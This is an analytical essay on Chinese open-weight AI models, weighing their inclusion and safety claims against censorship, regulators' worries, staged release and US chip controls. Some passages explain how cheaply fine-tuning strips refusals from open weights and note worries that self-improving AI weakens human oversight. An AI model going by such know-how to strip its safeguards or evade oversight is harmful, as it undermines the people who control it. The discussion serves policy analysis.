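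The official line has not changed, even though Beijing itself proposed in October to license exports of its most advanced weights. Four weeks later, in the People's Daily commentary *真正的领先，不惧开放共享* ("True leaders do not fear openness and sharing"), Cheng Zhenwei again called for technology to flow like water (程, 2026). Cheng complained that an American company was reportedly making some data-centre partners reserve at least 51 per cent of their services for non-Chinese customers. Chinese open source, Cheng said, was moving from handing out fish to building fisheries, citing DeepSeek's announcement that it would publish DeepInfer, the software it uses internally to run its models.

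### The limits on Fable and Mythos

In June 2026 the US government limited foreign access to Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models, citing national security. The Straits Times describes government pressure on American laboratories to curtail foreign access, but Meta.mk's *Си ја гледа Кина како лидер на новиот глобален поредок*, apparently a Macedonian version of the Reuters report, says the government abruptly pulled the models. The security concern is understandable because Mythos can exploit well-hidden flaws in popular software, sometimes without human supervision.

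Until then, Chinese writers who warned that an American supplier might cut off its foreign customers were mostly describing China's own experience. Anthropic, for example, already barred Chinese developers from its products. After June the warning applied to everyone outside the United States. A bank in São Paulo that had built its fraud checks on Fable could have lost the service because of a decision in Washington, even if it had paid its bills and broken no rule. The same checks built on a downloaded Qwen model would have kept working.

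But the bank would probably have had a weaker model all along. It would also have given up the protection of a developer who can withdraw a dangerous model.

Chinese advocates contrasted their open models with American restrictions. Tang Jie, the founder of Zhipu, argued that frontier AI should stay broadly accessible and not be controlled by a select few. Moonshot released Kimi K3 a month after the American limits. In September, American security agencies accused six Chinese companies of industrial-scale distillation, or training their models on the outputs of American ones. People's Daily replied that AI does not belong exclusively to any great power, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *《人民日报》：人工智能不是大国的专利*. People's Daily also said that American companies distil Chinese models too. It complained that American firms use regional restrictions in their user agreements to shut out Chinese competitors,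 while Chinese developers offer their open models to everyone, including Americans.

That last claim is true of the open models, but it omits that China restricts its own public's use of ChatGPT. Chinese users therefore lose access to American AI through restrictions on both the American and Chinese sides.

### What it takes to run a free model

Publishing a model removes the licence fee but not the cost of the hardware. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which Global Times' *China advances global AI governance on all fronts* (2026) calls the most of any open model in the world. Suppose a user stores each parameter in 4 bits, or half a byte, a common way to shrink a large model:

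2.8 × 10^12 parameters × 0.5 bytes = 1.4 × 10^12 bytes, or 1.4 terabytes

Nvidia's H100, a standard data-centre chip, has 80 gigabytes of memory, so 1,400 gigabytes of weights need at least 18 chips. A working system needs more, because the chips must also hold the intermediate results of every conversation in progress. Servers usually carry eight chips, so the user would probably rent three servers, with 24 chips in total. Renting them around the clock would cost about $420,000 a year at $2 per chip-hour, the rate DeepSeek assumed in its cost estimate for V3.

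A ministry or a large bank can afford that, but a rural school can't. The school could use one of the small Qwen models instead. At 4 bits, a model with 4 billion parameters takes up 2 gigabytes and runs on an ordinary laptop without an internet connection. It can translate a letter or explain homework, but it has one seven-hundredth of K3's parameters, so the school shouldn't expect it to do everything K3 can.

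People who cannot afford 18 chips can still use K3 through a company that runs it for them. If the licence allows it, several companies can host the same published weights, so they have to compete on price, and if one turns a customer away, the customer can try another. No closed model offers that protection. But these customers have to send their data to another company's machines, and that company needs the chips.

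### Who uses the models

Most figures on adoption come from Hugging Face, an American website where developers publish and download models. Meinhardt and colleagues report that models from Chinese developers accounted for 17.1 per cent of its downloads between August 2024 and August 2025, compared with 15.8 per cent for models from American developers. In June 2026 People's Daily cited a platform's report, presumably also from Hugging Face, that put the Chinese share over the past year at 41 per cent. People's Daily does not explain how the platform counted, so the two figures for the Chinese share may not be comparable.

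Downloads are also a poor measure of use. Hugging Face counts requests for files, and a developer's automated tests may request the same model many times a week. A company that downloads Qwen once and then serves a million customers counts once. Its figures also leave out copies that people get elsewhere, such as from ModelScope, Alibaba's own site. Small models have an advantage, since far more people can run them.

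*让人工智能成为造福全人类的国际公共产品* (2026) ("Making AI an international public good"), from the state news agency Xinhua, reports that Chinese open models have passed 10 billion total downloads. That is more than one for every person on earth, so automated systems must account for a great many of them.

Token counts come closer to measuring use. In August, People's Daily's *开放共赢是人工智能发展的必由之路* (2026) ("Openness and shared benefit are the only way forward for AI") stated that Chinese models handled at least 30 per cent of the tokens American companies used each week, with a peak of 46 per cent, citing an industry monitor it did not name. These numbers look like traffic from OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests on to hundreds of models and publishes how many tokens each one handles. If so, they cover customers who shop around, many of them small software firms looking for a low price, and leave out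 large companies that buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic and anyone who runs Qwen on their own servers. Measuring tokens rather than spending also overstates the share of cheap models, because customers use more tokens when the price is lower.

A figure for use inside China has the same problem. People's Daily reports that the country uses more than 140 trillion tokens a day and presents this as a result of the open-source ecosystem. But a national total would include closed services such as ByteDance's chatbot Doubao, so it is weak evidence for that claim.

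Developers also count derivatives, the altered versions of a model that people make and publish. Meinhardt and colleagues found that in September 2025 Chinese models were the basis for 63 per cent of new derivatives on Hugging Face. In the same month Qwen overtook Meta's Llama as the most downloaded family of language models on the site. Derivatives are better evidence than downloads that people are building on a model, because making one takes some work, though often very little. Many are compressed copies or quick experiments. The count also depends on makers declaring which model they started from, and it excludes versions that companies keep private.

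According to Xinhua, Airbnb runs its customer service on Qwen and has cut the time to resolve a problem from nearly three hours to six seconds. Most of that saving must come from automation itself, so it does not show that Qwen does the job better than an American model would. Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, said that Qwen was very good, fast and cheap, and the low price he cites is better evidence for the Chinese case.

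The figures are strong evidence that developers use Chinese models heavily, but much weaker evidence of inclusion. The most specific claims concern American companies, which could have paid for closed models and chose not to. For poorer countries, Chinese officials mostly cite particular projects. The ambassador to Moscow, for example, mentions a translation system in the earthquake zone in Myanmar, an operating system for mines in Thailand and weather warnings in Djibouti. These projects may well have done more good than Airbnb's chatbot, but China provided them as finished systems, which it could have done without publishing any weights.

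### National projects built on Chinese weights

Singapore offers a better example of what published weights make possible. AI Singapore, the national AI programme, develops Sea-Lion, a family of models for Southeast Asian languages such as Indonesian, Thai and Burmese. It built earlier versions by fine-tuning Llama and Gemma on text from the region, and in November 2025 it released a version built the same way from Qwen.

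Adapting an open model takes far less compute than training one from scratch. By the 6ND rule, training a 32-billion-parameter model on a further 100 billion tokens takes about 1.9 × 10^22 FLOP. DeepSeek used about 170 times as much to train V3. A country that could never afford the original training can therefore have a model that works in its languages and run it within its borders. Developers of closed models sometimes let customers fine-tune them, but keep the result on their own servers.

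The Japanese internet company Rakuten built Rakuten AI 3.0 on a DeepSeek model, with support from a government programme to strengthen domestic AI. Japan is a rich American ally with many engineers and could have bought access to any American model. For the Japanese government, "inclusive" seems to mean having a model that a Japanese company controls, more than having a cheap one.

Neither project makes its country a developer of frontier models. Luigi Gambardella, who heads an association for digital ties between China and Europe, told Yuyuan Tantian, in remarks published by HK01, that AI might divide countries into those that sell it and those that can only buy it. Sea-Lion puts Singapore between the two groups, because Singapore can make its own product but still depends on a developer in Hangzhou or California for the next base model.

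### Censorship

Chinese rules require public chatbots to uphold "core socialist values", and developers train their models to comply. DeepSeek's R1, for instance, avoids questions about the 1989 killings around Tiananmen Square. A model that does not answer questions about the status of Taiwan or the camps in Xinjiang is less inclusive for a Taiwanese student or a Uyghur exile than for most people.

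The Chinese reply is that users can change this. People's Daily says that anyone who downloads an open model can set its operating rules and safety policies instead of following the uniform rules of someone else's platform. Perplexity, an American search company that Zhang lists among R1's adopters, retrained R1 to answer the questions that DeepSeek had taught it to avoid, and published the new weights. Users who dislike the slant of a closed American model don't have this option. Yuyuan Tantian's essay also quotes the American writer Kevin Kelly, who thinks that most models share much the same culture and biases, perhaps because their developers train them on the same material.

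The reply has merit, but it works best for organisations with engineers. A teacher with a small Qwen model on a laptop will almost certainly use it as it comes. A refusal is also easier to remove than a slant, because a team has to find a bias before it can train it away. Anyone can see that a model has declined to talk about Tiananmen Square, but readers may not notice that a smooth summary of Tibetan history is selective.

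### Dependence on a new supplier

A country that escapes dependence on American companies might end up depending on Chinese ones instead. Some Chinese writers come close to saying that this is the aim. HK01's *WAICO重塑全球AI治理新格局* (2026) ("WAICO reshapes global AI governance"), a Hong Kong opinion piece, denies that China founded WAICO out of self-interest, but says the organisation gives China an early position in the AI markets of the global south and will help Chinese industry break through American restrictions. It describes the other members' AI industries as weak or almost non-existent, and expects them to grow a great deal. Zhu Yue, a law specialist at Tongji University, is more open about the mixed motives. He told Global Times' *China’s latest AI scientific model highlights unique open-source ecosystem* (2026) that "Chinese-style open source" combines a belief in shared prosperity with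 a national strategy of technological self-reliance.

Self-interest doesn't make the models less useful to others. The Chinese answer to the objection is again that users can run the weights themselves. This lets them keep using the models they already have, but doesn't guarantee them the next version. If new releases stopped, someone who needs an up-to-date model to find software flaws would be worse off within months, while a clinic that uses an old model to sort its letters might never notice.

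Adoption also creates less dependence when users can easily switch models. AI Singapore has built Sea-Lion on models from Meta, Google and Alibaba, which suggests that a competent team can switch. This supports the argument about inclusion, but it is another problem for Liu's plan to set world standards through adoption.

### Closed Chinese models and open American ones

The contrast between an open China and a closed America is oversimplified. Doubao, one of the most popular chatbots in China, runs on closed models, and Alibaba has kept some of its strongest Qwen models closed. Global Times responds by citing an April 2026 New York Times report that almost all of China's top-performing systems were widely available, which was a fair description of the general pattern. But the companies decide what to publish, and Yang Zhilin's remark that laggards give their models away suggests that Chinese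 companies could publish fewer of theirs if they caught up.

American companies also publish open models. OpenAI released open-weight models in August 2025, and Meta released Muse Glimmer on 10 August 2026, the day People's Daily printed its column about Chinese models becoming a necessity for many foreign developers. The column's best evidence of that necessity is a letter to the US government from an association of nearly 200 Silicon Valley start-ups, which opposed restrictions on Chinese open-weight models. The association said restrictions would stifle competition and amount to a tax on intelligence. Start-ups benefit from free models of any origin, but these would have had much less reason to write if American open models, which trailed many Chinese ones in the December 2025 rankings, had already met their needs.

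If Muse Glimmer or a successor closed that gap, Sea-Lion's engineers could switch back to an American base without any loss to Burmese speakers. The benefits that Zhang and People's Daily describe come from published weights, and most of the best published weights are currently Chinese.

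## The Chinese case that openness is safer, and Chinese doubts

Chinese advocates of open models argue that openness makes AI safer, because outsiders can examine the models and no single company or government controls them. Global Times and Tang Jie, the co-founder of Z.ai, have made this case most forcefully. China's internet regulator, its economic planners and the chief AI scientist at Tencent have been more cautious.

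### Nuclear energy or nuclear weapons

On 16 July 2026 Moonshot released Kimi K3, which within a day took first place from Anthropic's Fable 5 on a popular coding leaderboard, according to The Wire China. Six days after the release, Global Times published an editorial about a New York Times commentator's comparison of US and Chinese approaches to advanced AI. The commentator had written that the United States treats it like nuclear weapons, a hugely destructive power to guard jealously, while China treats it more like nuclear energy, a "lower-risk technology" that countries can share and sell.

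Global Times called the nuclear comparison a little imprecise but based its argument on it. It argued that people who see AI as a weapon assume their country is secure only while it has a monopoly, so they treat every advance elsewhere as a loss. The newspaper expects this approach to fail because AI spreads much faster than nuclear technology did, and people can copy and retrain a model fairly cheaply. Nuclear energy also carries enormous risks, but countries kept it and manage them through "international standards, technological cooperation and safety regulation". For AI, the newspaper recommends involving more people in governance, making the technology "more transparent and subject to scrutiny", and letting the rules develop as people use it.

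The point about cheap copying applies only to models whose weights are already public. Nobody outside Anthropic can copy Mythos cheaply without stealing its weights, and distillation produces an imitation at best. Some of the rapid spread that Global Times treats as inherent to AI therefore happens because Chinese companies choose to publish their weights, which they could stop doing.

The weapons comparison doesn't fit American policy very well either, because American companies sell access to most of their models around the world, and nobody sells access to warheads that way. The limits on Mythos come closer to what the newspaper describes.

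### Tang Jie's argument

Tang is a professor at Tsinghua University who started Z.ai, then called Zhipu, with state backing. He told staff in a July memo that genuine security comes from broad participation, sharing and oversight rather than technological barriers, according to *Zhipu founder backs open-source AI as global security debate intensifies*, a Bloomberg report in Business Standard. He said the company was reaching higher with one hand while the other "lays the road ahead", meaning that it makes its best models widely accessible.

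His company had taken the same position in June, a day after the American order on Fable and Mythos. The Context's *GLM-5.2 Goes Fully Open* (2026) quotes the company's promise of "radical openness" and its view that frontier intelligence should not be a privilege that a few people monopolise and can revoke at any time. This position was also good marketing for GLM-5.2, the open model the company was releasing.

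Tang does take the risks seriously. TechNode's *Zhipu AI founder outlines Touch High plan for AGI research* (2026) lists four research priorities from his July letter: long tasks, autonomous agents, models that train themselves, and "extreme safety governance". He singled out mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a model's decisions by studying its internal calculations. By November he was calling recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve AI development, a critical path to artificial general intelligence. *China's self-improving AI advances towards AGI* (Li, 2026) reports that he also expected it to create new risks for human oversight.

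That last worry is hard to reconcile with his case for openness. If Z.ai published a model that could do most of the work of building its own successor, anyone with enough chips could start that process, and no one would know how many people had. Participation would be broad, but it is much less clear who would oversee it.

Tang may have been addressing Beijing as much as Washington. He wrote the memo after Reuters had reported that the Chinese government was considering limits on foreign access to the country's best open models, and The Next Web's *Zhipu's founder says frontier AI should stay open to everyone* points out that his own government might disagree. He also wrote in the memo that his company's founding principle was that AI should serve national strategic purposes. A founder who wants to keep publishing models has good reason to remind officials of that principle, but it is in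 tension with the claim that frontier AI belongs to everyone.

### Licences, inspectors and uranium

Countries can share nuclear energy fairly safely because they control it tightly. A national regulator licenses each reactor. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries without nuclear weapons let inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency count their nuclear material, seal containers and install cameras. The agency worries about quantities as small as 8 kilograms of plutonium, roughly enough for one bomb. Supplier countries, including China, also require licences for exports of reactors and fuel.

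None of this happens with downloaded weights. Users need no government licence to run Kimi K3, no inspector visits them, and no one can count the copies. If governments applied to AI the methods that Global Times praises in nuclear energy, most open release of advanced models would end. Those methods look more like the AI Diffusion rule, with its export licences and easier terms for allies, than like anything Moonshot does. A nuclear power station sells electricity and keeps its uranium, so a company that keeps its weights and sells access through an API resembles it more closely than an open-weight developer does.

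Physics helps nuclear regulators too. Fuel for an ordinary power reactor contains about 3 to 5 per cent uranium-235, and a bomb needs around 90 per cent. Closing that gap takes an enrichment plant with a great many centrifuges, which is expensive and hard to hide. The nearest equivalent for an open-weight model is fine-tuning it to stop refusing dangerous requests. Suppose someone does this to DeepSeek's V3 with 10 million tokens of examples. By the 6ND rule, the work takes

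6 × 3.7 × 10^10 × 10^7 ≈ 2.2 × 10^18 FLOP

V3's original training took about 1.5 million times as much compute. At 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second, the fine-tuning would take one chip an hour and a half, although V3 is too large to fit on one. Fine-tuning on this scale cannot add much expertise to a model, but it can make available expertise that the developer trained the model to withhold.

The history of nuclear energy is also less reassuring than Global Times suggests. In 1974 India tested a nuclear explosive made with plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. Supplier countries responded by forming a group to tighten export rules, and China joined it thirty years later.

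The comparison is unfair to most open models, though, because they are far less dangerous than plutonium. It would make no sense to inspect a school that runs a small Qwen model on a laptop. The nuclear precedent is relevant only to models that could help someone do serious damage, and for those it supports control.

### What outsiders can do with the weights

Global Times would have a stronger case if it dropped the nuclear comparison and argued instead that open weights let outsiders examine a model. A researcher with the weights can record the model's internal calculations as it writes an answer, change some of them and see how the answer changes. She can also fine-tune the model as an attacker would and measure how easily its safeguards can be removed. A customer with only API access can do little of this without the developer's help, and a developer who dislikes her findings can close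 her account.

Published weights also make results easier to check. A laboratory in Delhi and another in Berlin can confirm that they have identical files and repeat each other's tests, even years later. The developer of a closed model can change it at any time, so a second team may not be testing the same model.

American officials accept part of this argument. NTIA's *Public Safety*, part of an earlier US government report on open weights, says that experiments with available weights often help researchers defend against previously unknown attacks. But the same experiments can also show malicious people how to exploit closed models, it says, because open and closed models share some properties and open ones are easier to manipulate. It also found that safeguards designed for closed models do not work reliably once a model's weights are public.

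Advocates often point to open-source software, where programmers read one another's code, find mistakes and publish corrections. This generally works well, but it can be slow. The Heartbleed flaw, which let attackers steal secrets from the memory of secure web servers, was in widely used public code for about two years before anyone reported it in 2014. Weights are harder to inspect than code because nobody can read 671 billion numbers and understand what they do, which is why Tang wants more research on interpretability.

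Openness protects a model's users from its errors much better than it protects other people from misuse, because the benefit of scrutiny depends on whether users want the fault fixed. A hospital that learns its model gives wrong drug doses will install a corrected version as soon as it can. But if the fault is that the model will write malware for anyone who asks, people who want malware will keep the old version.

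The other good argument for openness is that it spreads power. If only one company has a model that can find hidden flaws in most software, that company and its government could break into other countries' systems while everyone else struggles to find the same flaws. The June order showed that Washington is willing to decide who may use such a model. Kevin Xu, who writes the newsletter Interconnected, argues in ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* that a model that can find and exploit flaws is just as good at patching them. If a hospital in Manila has the model, its engineers can look for flaws in their own network.

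Defenders still have to fix the holes in time. An attacker needs only one serious hole that they have left open, and many hospitals take months to install a patch they already have. Published weights also spread power less evenly than the argument implies, because someone with 10,000 chips can run far more copies of a model than someone with eight. Even so, control of the best AI by two or three companies and one government has dangers of its own, which a safety case based only on misuse by amateurs leaves out.

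### Xi on openness and control

Xi supported both openness and control in his Shanghai speech, but did not explain how to combine them. Under the first of his four principles, on innovation, he encouraged open source. Under the second, on security, he asked for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response systems to "prevent abuses and malicious use". He also told countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept" in AI and putting one country's security above that of others, a remark presumably aimed at Washington.

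Officials can accurately quote Xi's first principle to promote open models or his second to restrict them. Even his demand that AI stay "always under human control" leaves room for argument, because a criminal who downloads a model and uses it to attack a bank is still a human controlling it.

Homeland Security News Wire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft* concludes that Beijing's messages on open models are inconsistent. It describes Xi's encouragement of open source as unconditional, but reports that the planning ministry has tied open sharing to compliance systems and that the standards body has begun drafting rules on how developers release and reuse open models. If those rules become binding, a Chinese company might have to meet safety requirements before publishing its weights, even for users at home. The Commerce Ministry's October proposal, by contrast, concerns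 exports.

### The regulators' worries

The most influential official warnings about open weights predate the 2026 argument. On 15 September 2025, the standards committee TC260 released the AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0. The committee drafts many of China's technical AI standards under the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the main internet and AI regulator. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, note that the framework is not binding, but call it the first authoritative Chinese discussion of the risks of open weights. Experts from Alibaba and Huawei contributed, so it was not only the work of officials who dislike open models.

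The drafters' two main worries about openness were that defects in a base model would pass to the many models built on it, and that open models would make it "easier for criminals to train 'malicious models'". The first worry bears on the argument that outside scrutiny makes open models safer. Outsiders may well find a flaw in Qwen, but by then thousands of derivatives may contain it, and their developers may no longer be maintaining them.

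As Sheehan and Singer point out, the drafters' only remedy was to propose that someone do more to assess how flaws spread from base models and open-source models. The framework is more detailed on extreme risks. Its drafters warned that terrorists might use AI to learn about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and advised developers to leave sensitive material on those subjects out of the training data. They also wanted humans to keep the final decision at critical stages, with "circuit breakers and one-click control" for emergencies.

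These measures differ in how well they still work after a model's weights are released. If a developer leaves instructions for making nerve agents out of the training data, every copy of the model starts without them. A circuit breaker only helps if the person operating the system wants to use it, and DeepSeek can't switch off a copy of R1 that someone else is running on their own hardware.

The framework's risk grades present a similar difficulty. SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* explains that there are five, from low to extremely serious, and that the grade depends on how intelligent the AI system is, what people use it for and on what scale. A company that runs a chatbot knows all three, but a company that publishes weights knows how capable the model is on the day of release and can only guess what people will use it for and on what scale.

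None of this amounted to opposition to open models. According to the version of the announcement in Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, the framework was also meant to promote "the inclusive sharing of technological achievements worldwide". Sheehan and Singer judged in 2025 that Beijing still gave development more weight than risk, in both practice and rhetoric. But they also observed that China tends to turn such guidance into binding standards much faster than the United States. TC260 mapped out the standards needed for the framework's first version within four months, and ten days after releasing the second version it invited organisations to help draft a standard on grading risks.

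The CAC can impose new requirements through its existing review process. Matt Sheehan told ChinaTalk that before releasing a model, developers must send the CAC results from many tests and give its officials accounts to try the model. In 2023, while the CAC was working out the rules, this process delayed releases by three to six months. Most of the testing concerns political and social content, and Sheehan said the required tests did not cover cyber-attacks. He expected the CAC to add tests for these. It had recently made MiniMax add safeguards against writing malicious code.

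The CAC does scrutinize models, but in private, and it has focused mostly on whether they say the wrong thing about politics. This differs from the scrutiny that Global Times describes.

The institutions differ partly because their jobs differ. Global Times presents China's case to foreign readers and bears no responsibility if a model helps someone attack a power station. The CAC would probably have to answer for such an attack. The planning ministry, the National Development and Reform Commission, wants factories and hospitals to adopt AI quickly, and a serious accident would slow adoption. In early November the commission said it was speeding up new safety standards and ethical guidelines, and one of its officials said China would build security measures into the development process.

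### Tencent's threshold and the companies' precautions

Yao Shunyu, a former OpenAI employee who is now Tencent's chief AI scientist, gave one of the plainest warnings from inside the Chinese industry. At an event in Hong Kong in November 2026, he said that models' cyber abilities, and soon their biological ones, would "reach a threshold where it's actually possible to do harm". Ding and Anderson's Bloomberg report does not quote him as opposing open release. But if he is right, the fact that a company's last model did little damage doesn't show that its next one is safe to publish.

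Several companies had already changed what they release. According to Ding and Anderson, Tencent reduced the cyber functions of its Hy4 model before releasing it in November, and Moonshot did much the same with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Alibaba launched its latest flagship Qwen model without releasing the weights. Tang's company, Z.ai, carried out security reviews and warned organisations about weaknesses in their systems before it published GLM-5.3 in August, although his argument about barriers might seem to rule out such precautions.

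It is hard to tell how much the companies acted out of conviction. Most of these steps followed the Commerce Ministry's proposal, and a company that expects new restrictions has good reason to look responsible. Alibaba can also make more money from a model that customers have to rent. Z.ai's precautions are better evidence of real concern because they came two months before the proposal, although Reuters had already reported by then that Beijing was considering limits.

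Removing offensive material from the training data is harder to undo than training a model to refuse. Fine-tuning can easily undo a refusal, but restoring missing knowledge requires collecting the material and teaching it to the model, which takes more skill and computing power. Xiaojian Li, who founded the Chinese AI safety company Fangcun AI, told Ding and Anderson that this approach was "a good balance between cost and effectiveness", but that no existing method could remove the risk completely.

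Offence and defence overlap, because a model that understands why a piece of code is unsafe is part of the way to exploiting it. Ding and Anderson report that the new Chinese models are better at defence and weaker at attack, but a skilled user may be able to use some of that defensive ability to attack.

### Releasing in stages

Staged release would keep much of the benefit of openness while delaying the danger. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report from outside China, proposes several levels of access, with developers opening a model further as they show that it is safe in a given context. It criticizes treating openness as a goal in itself, which is roughly what "radical openness" means.

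Sheehan expects China to have something like Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for giving Mythos to selected organisations so they can find and fix flaws before attackers do. A Chinese developer would first give a dangerous model to the government, then to important companies, then to a wider group, and might eventually publish the weights. Xu also expects a delay while banks, regulated industries and public infrastructure patch their systems. These are outside analysts' forecasts, not Chinese proposals, but Sheehan says influential Chinese thinkers have begun writing about how to protect government systems and critical infrastructure first.

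The plan fits Chinese institutions fairly well, because the CAC already sees models before release and can hold them back. It also gives Global Times and the regulators part of what each wants, since the weights would still become public eventually. Foreign users might benefit less. If only Chinese banks and ministries get the early version, a bank in Nairobi would receive the model at the same time as criminals who could use it against the bank.

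Staging also works much better for software than for biology. A few months' notice may be enough for a well-run company to patch its servers. If Yao is right that dangerous biological abilities are coming soon, the same delay would achieve far less. Developing, testing and distributing a vaccine usually takes longer, and defenders would first have to know which pathogen to prepare for.

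## The case for chip controls when the weights are public

Staged release gives defenders time after a developer has built a dangerous model. Chip controls, if they work, delay the model itself, because a developer with fewer chips takes longer to build it. Supporters of the controls soon had to explain why this delay still mattered when Chinese developers were giving their models away. Nine days after DeepSeek published R1, Amodei (2025) wrote in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that R1 made the controls more important and did not undermine the case for them.

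Gregory Allen, an analyst at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, was more cautious. In March 2025 he wrote in *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* that the controls could "at best slow and disrupt Chinese efforts, not stop them". He thought it unrealistic to expect an American lead of more than a year or two, even with extremely aggressive controls.

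### Chips and the next model

When R1 appeared, developers had only recently learned to improve a model's reasoning by rewarding it for correct answers, and a little spending still produced a large improvement. Amodei therefore thought that several companies could make good reasoning models for the moment. He called this a "crossover point", as quoted in PYMNTS's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*, and predicted that it would "rapidly cease to be true" as companies scaled up their training. He expected AI smarter than almost everyone at almost everything to need millions of chips. Downloading R1 gives a developer no additional chips for training its successor.

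Figures in Allen's paper allow a rough estimate of how much time a chip shortage costs a developer. They come from the research institute Epoch AI, which estimated that better methods made computing power go three times as far each year, while developers also used 4.6 times as much of it. Together these multiply a leading developer's effective computing power by 3 × 4.6 = 13.8 a year. Suppose a Chinese developer uses the same methods and grows at the same rate, but always has a tenth of the leader's chips. It reaches the leader's present level after t years, where

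13.8^t = 10, so t = ln 10 ÷ ln 13.8 ≈ 0.88

A tenfold advantage in chips therefore delays the Chinese developer by only ten and a half months. If the controls stop it from adding any chips at all, it can catch up only through better methods, and the delay rises to about 2.1 years (3^t = 10). After another year of American growth, the leader would have 46 times as many chips and the delay would be about three and a half years. On these assumptions, controls delay China much longer if they freeze its stock of chips than if they keep it at a constant disadvantage, so their defenders have good reason to worry about smuggling and about every new licence for H200s.

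Real models do not follow computing power this neatly. xAI trained Grok 4 with 5 × 10^26 FLOP and Alibaba trained Qwen3-Max with 1.5 × 10^25, according to *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. At the faster growth rate, that 33-fold difference would mean a 16-month delay. But Luong writes that the performance gap narrowed dramatically in 2025, and distillation may explain part of that.

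Chips also limit how many people a developer can serve. After R1 came out, DeepSeek suffered outages and stopped accepting new users. The company blamed cyber-attacks, but Allen thinks a shortage of computing capacity is far more likely. OpenAI was then serving 400 million people a week. In July 2026, Moonshot stopped taking new subscriptions three days after unveiling Kimi K3 because demand had overwhelmed its computers, according to Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*.

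Moonshot planned to publish K3's weights about a week later, which would let other companies host the model. Critics of the controls can fairly call that a way round the shortage, but Moonshot would still be turning away subscribers whose fees could have helped pay for its next model. Some Chinese developers are trying to recover part of that money. According to a November report by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's select committee on China, new licences require some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements.

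Allen adds that Nvidia could not make enough chips to meet demand, so any chip it did not sell to China went to another customer, usually an American one. He counts this as a benefit, which it is for American power, but it is closer to a drawback for the safety case. Moving 100,000 chips from Hangzhou to Texas widens the American lead partly by speeding up the next American model, so it does not provide the extra time that some people want before very powerful AI arrives.

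In May 2026 Anthropic restated its case for controls in a paper with two scenarios for 2028. In the first, policymakers have tightened the chip controls, disrupted distillation and sped up the use of AI in democracies, which have a commanding lead. In the second, they have failed to build on the American lead or have loosened the controls, and China is competitive near the frontier. Jeffrey Ding, in ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, accuses the company of "unfounded confidence in asserted opinions not based in fact". The choice of scenarios supports his complaint, because it leaves out the one that critics expect, in which Washington tightens the controls and Chinese developers keep up anyway. Anthropic also competes with Kimi and Qwen for customers, so tighter controls would benefit it even if they made nobody safer.

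### Slowing developers who publish their weights

Open release can make chip controls more valuable. When the controls delay a closed Chinese model, they mainly limit what China can do, but when they delay a model whose weights will be published, they also delay access for anyone with a suitable server, including criminals, armies and hobbyists.

In one example from the House committees' report, an American developer said in September that Z.ai's newest open-weight model could build complete cyber exploits about as well as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. If that is right, and tighter controls would have extended the five months to eight, hospitals and banks everywhere would have had three more months to repair their systems before attackers could download such a model.

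The public gets a dangerous capability when any developer in the world first publishes the weights of a model that has it. That date depends on when each developer achieves the capability and how long it then waits to publish. Chip controls delay the first step for Chinese developers. This delays public access only if a Chinese developer would have published first, and only if chips, rather than talent or data, limit its progress. If Meta would have published an equally capable model two months after Z.ai, the controls can delay public access by at most two months.

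The same reasoning applies to American open-weight developers, because a delay at Meta could postpone public access just as a delay at Z.ai could. This is awkward for the Trump administration, which supports American open weights. Some people have applied the reasoning to American developers, and an August essay in Just Security criticises a proposal to restrict their open-weight releases.

### Why the effects might come late

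DeepSeek trained R1 on H800s, which the first American limits had failed to catch. Allen explains that the October 2022 rule covered only chips that exceeded limits on both processing power and interconnect speed, which is how fast chips exchange data. Officials assumed that Nvidia would need years to design a chip that stayed under one of the limits. They did not know that Nvidia builds tiny fuses into its chips to switch off defective parts. Nvidia blew fuses on its A100s to slow their interconnect, left their processing power alone, and sold them to China as A800s. The H800 needed only minor re-engineering.

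Former officials told Allen that the government understood the loophole in its 2022 controls by December of that year. It closed the loophole in October 2023. In the meantime, Nvidia's sales to China exceeded $9 billion, though not all of that was for AI chips. The AI chips kept working after the rule changed, and the models that Chinese developers trained on them appeared a year or more later. So in early 2025, people were judging the 2023 controls by models that depended heavily on chips sold through the 2022 loophole.

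Allen expected the controls to matter most as American companies grew to use ten, a hundred and then a thousand times more computing power. Chinese chipmakers would struggle to keep up because they cannot buy extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on chips and which only the Dutch company ASML makes. ASML's chief executive has said the ban on these machines will leave China 10 to 15 years behind.

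This is a good explanation of R1, but it gets weaker with each year that Chinese models stay close to American ones. Defenders can credit the controls if Chinese models fall behind, and otherwise say that the effects have yet to arrive. They can also say that Washington has never given strict controls a fair trial, since it has again let Nvidia sell H20s and H200s to China.

Allen's own account suggests the trial might never be fair. Huawei used shell companies to get more than 2 million AI chip dies from TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer. The American plan to restrict high-bandwidth memory leaked four months before it took effect, and Huawei stockpiled about a year's supply. Allen calls this "attacking without the surprise". The controls still depend on the government that leaked the plan and took almost a year to correct a mistake it had recognised.

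In 2026 defenders of the controls are still complaining about enforcement. In November the Commerce Department put Megaspeed, a company it suspected of diverting chips to China, on its Entity List, which restricts what a company can buy from American suppliers. Chris McGuire, who worked on export controls in the Biden White House, objected that the department had left out a designation that extends the restrictions to more foreign-made goods. He expected the listing to have essentially no effect, since TSMC makes most of Nvidia's AI chips in Taiwan. Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* disputes this, because another American rule already covers advanced AI chips wherever they are made.

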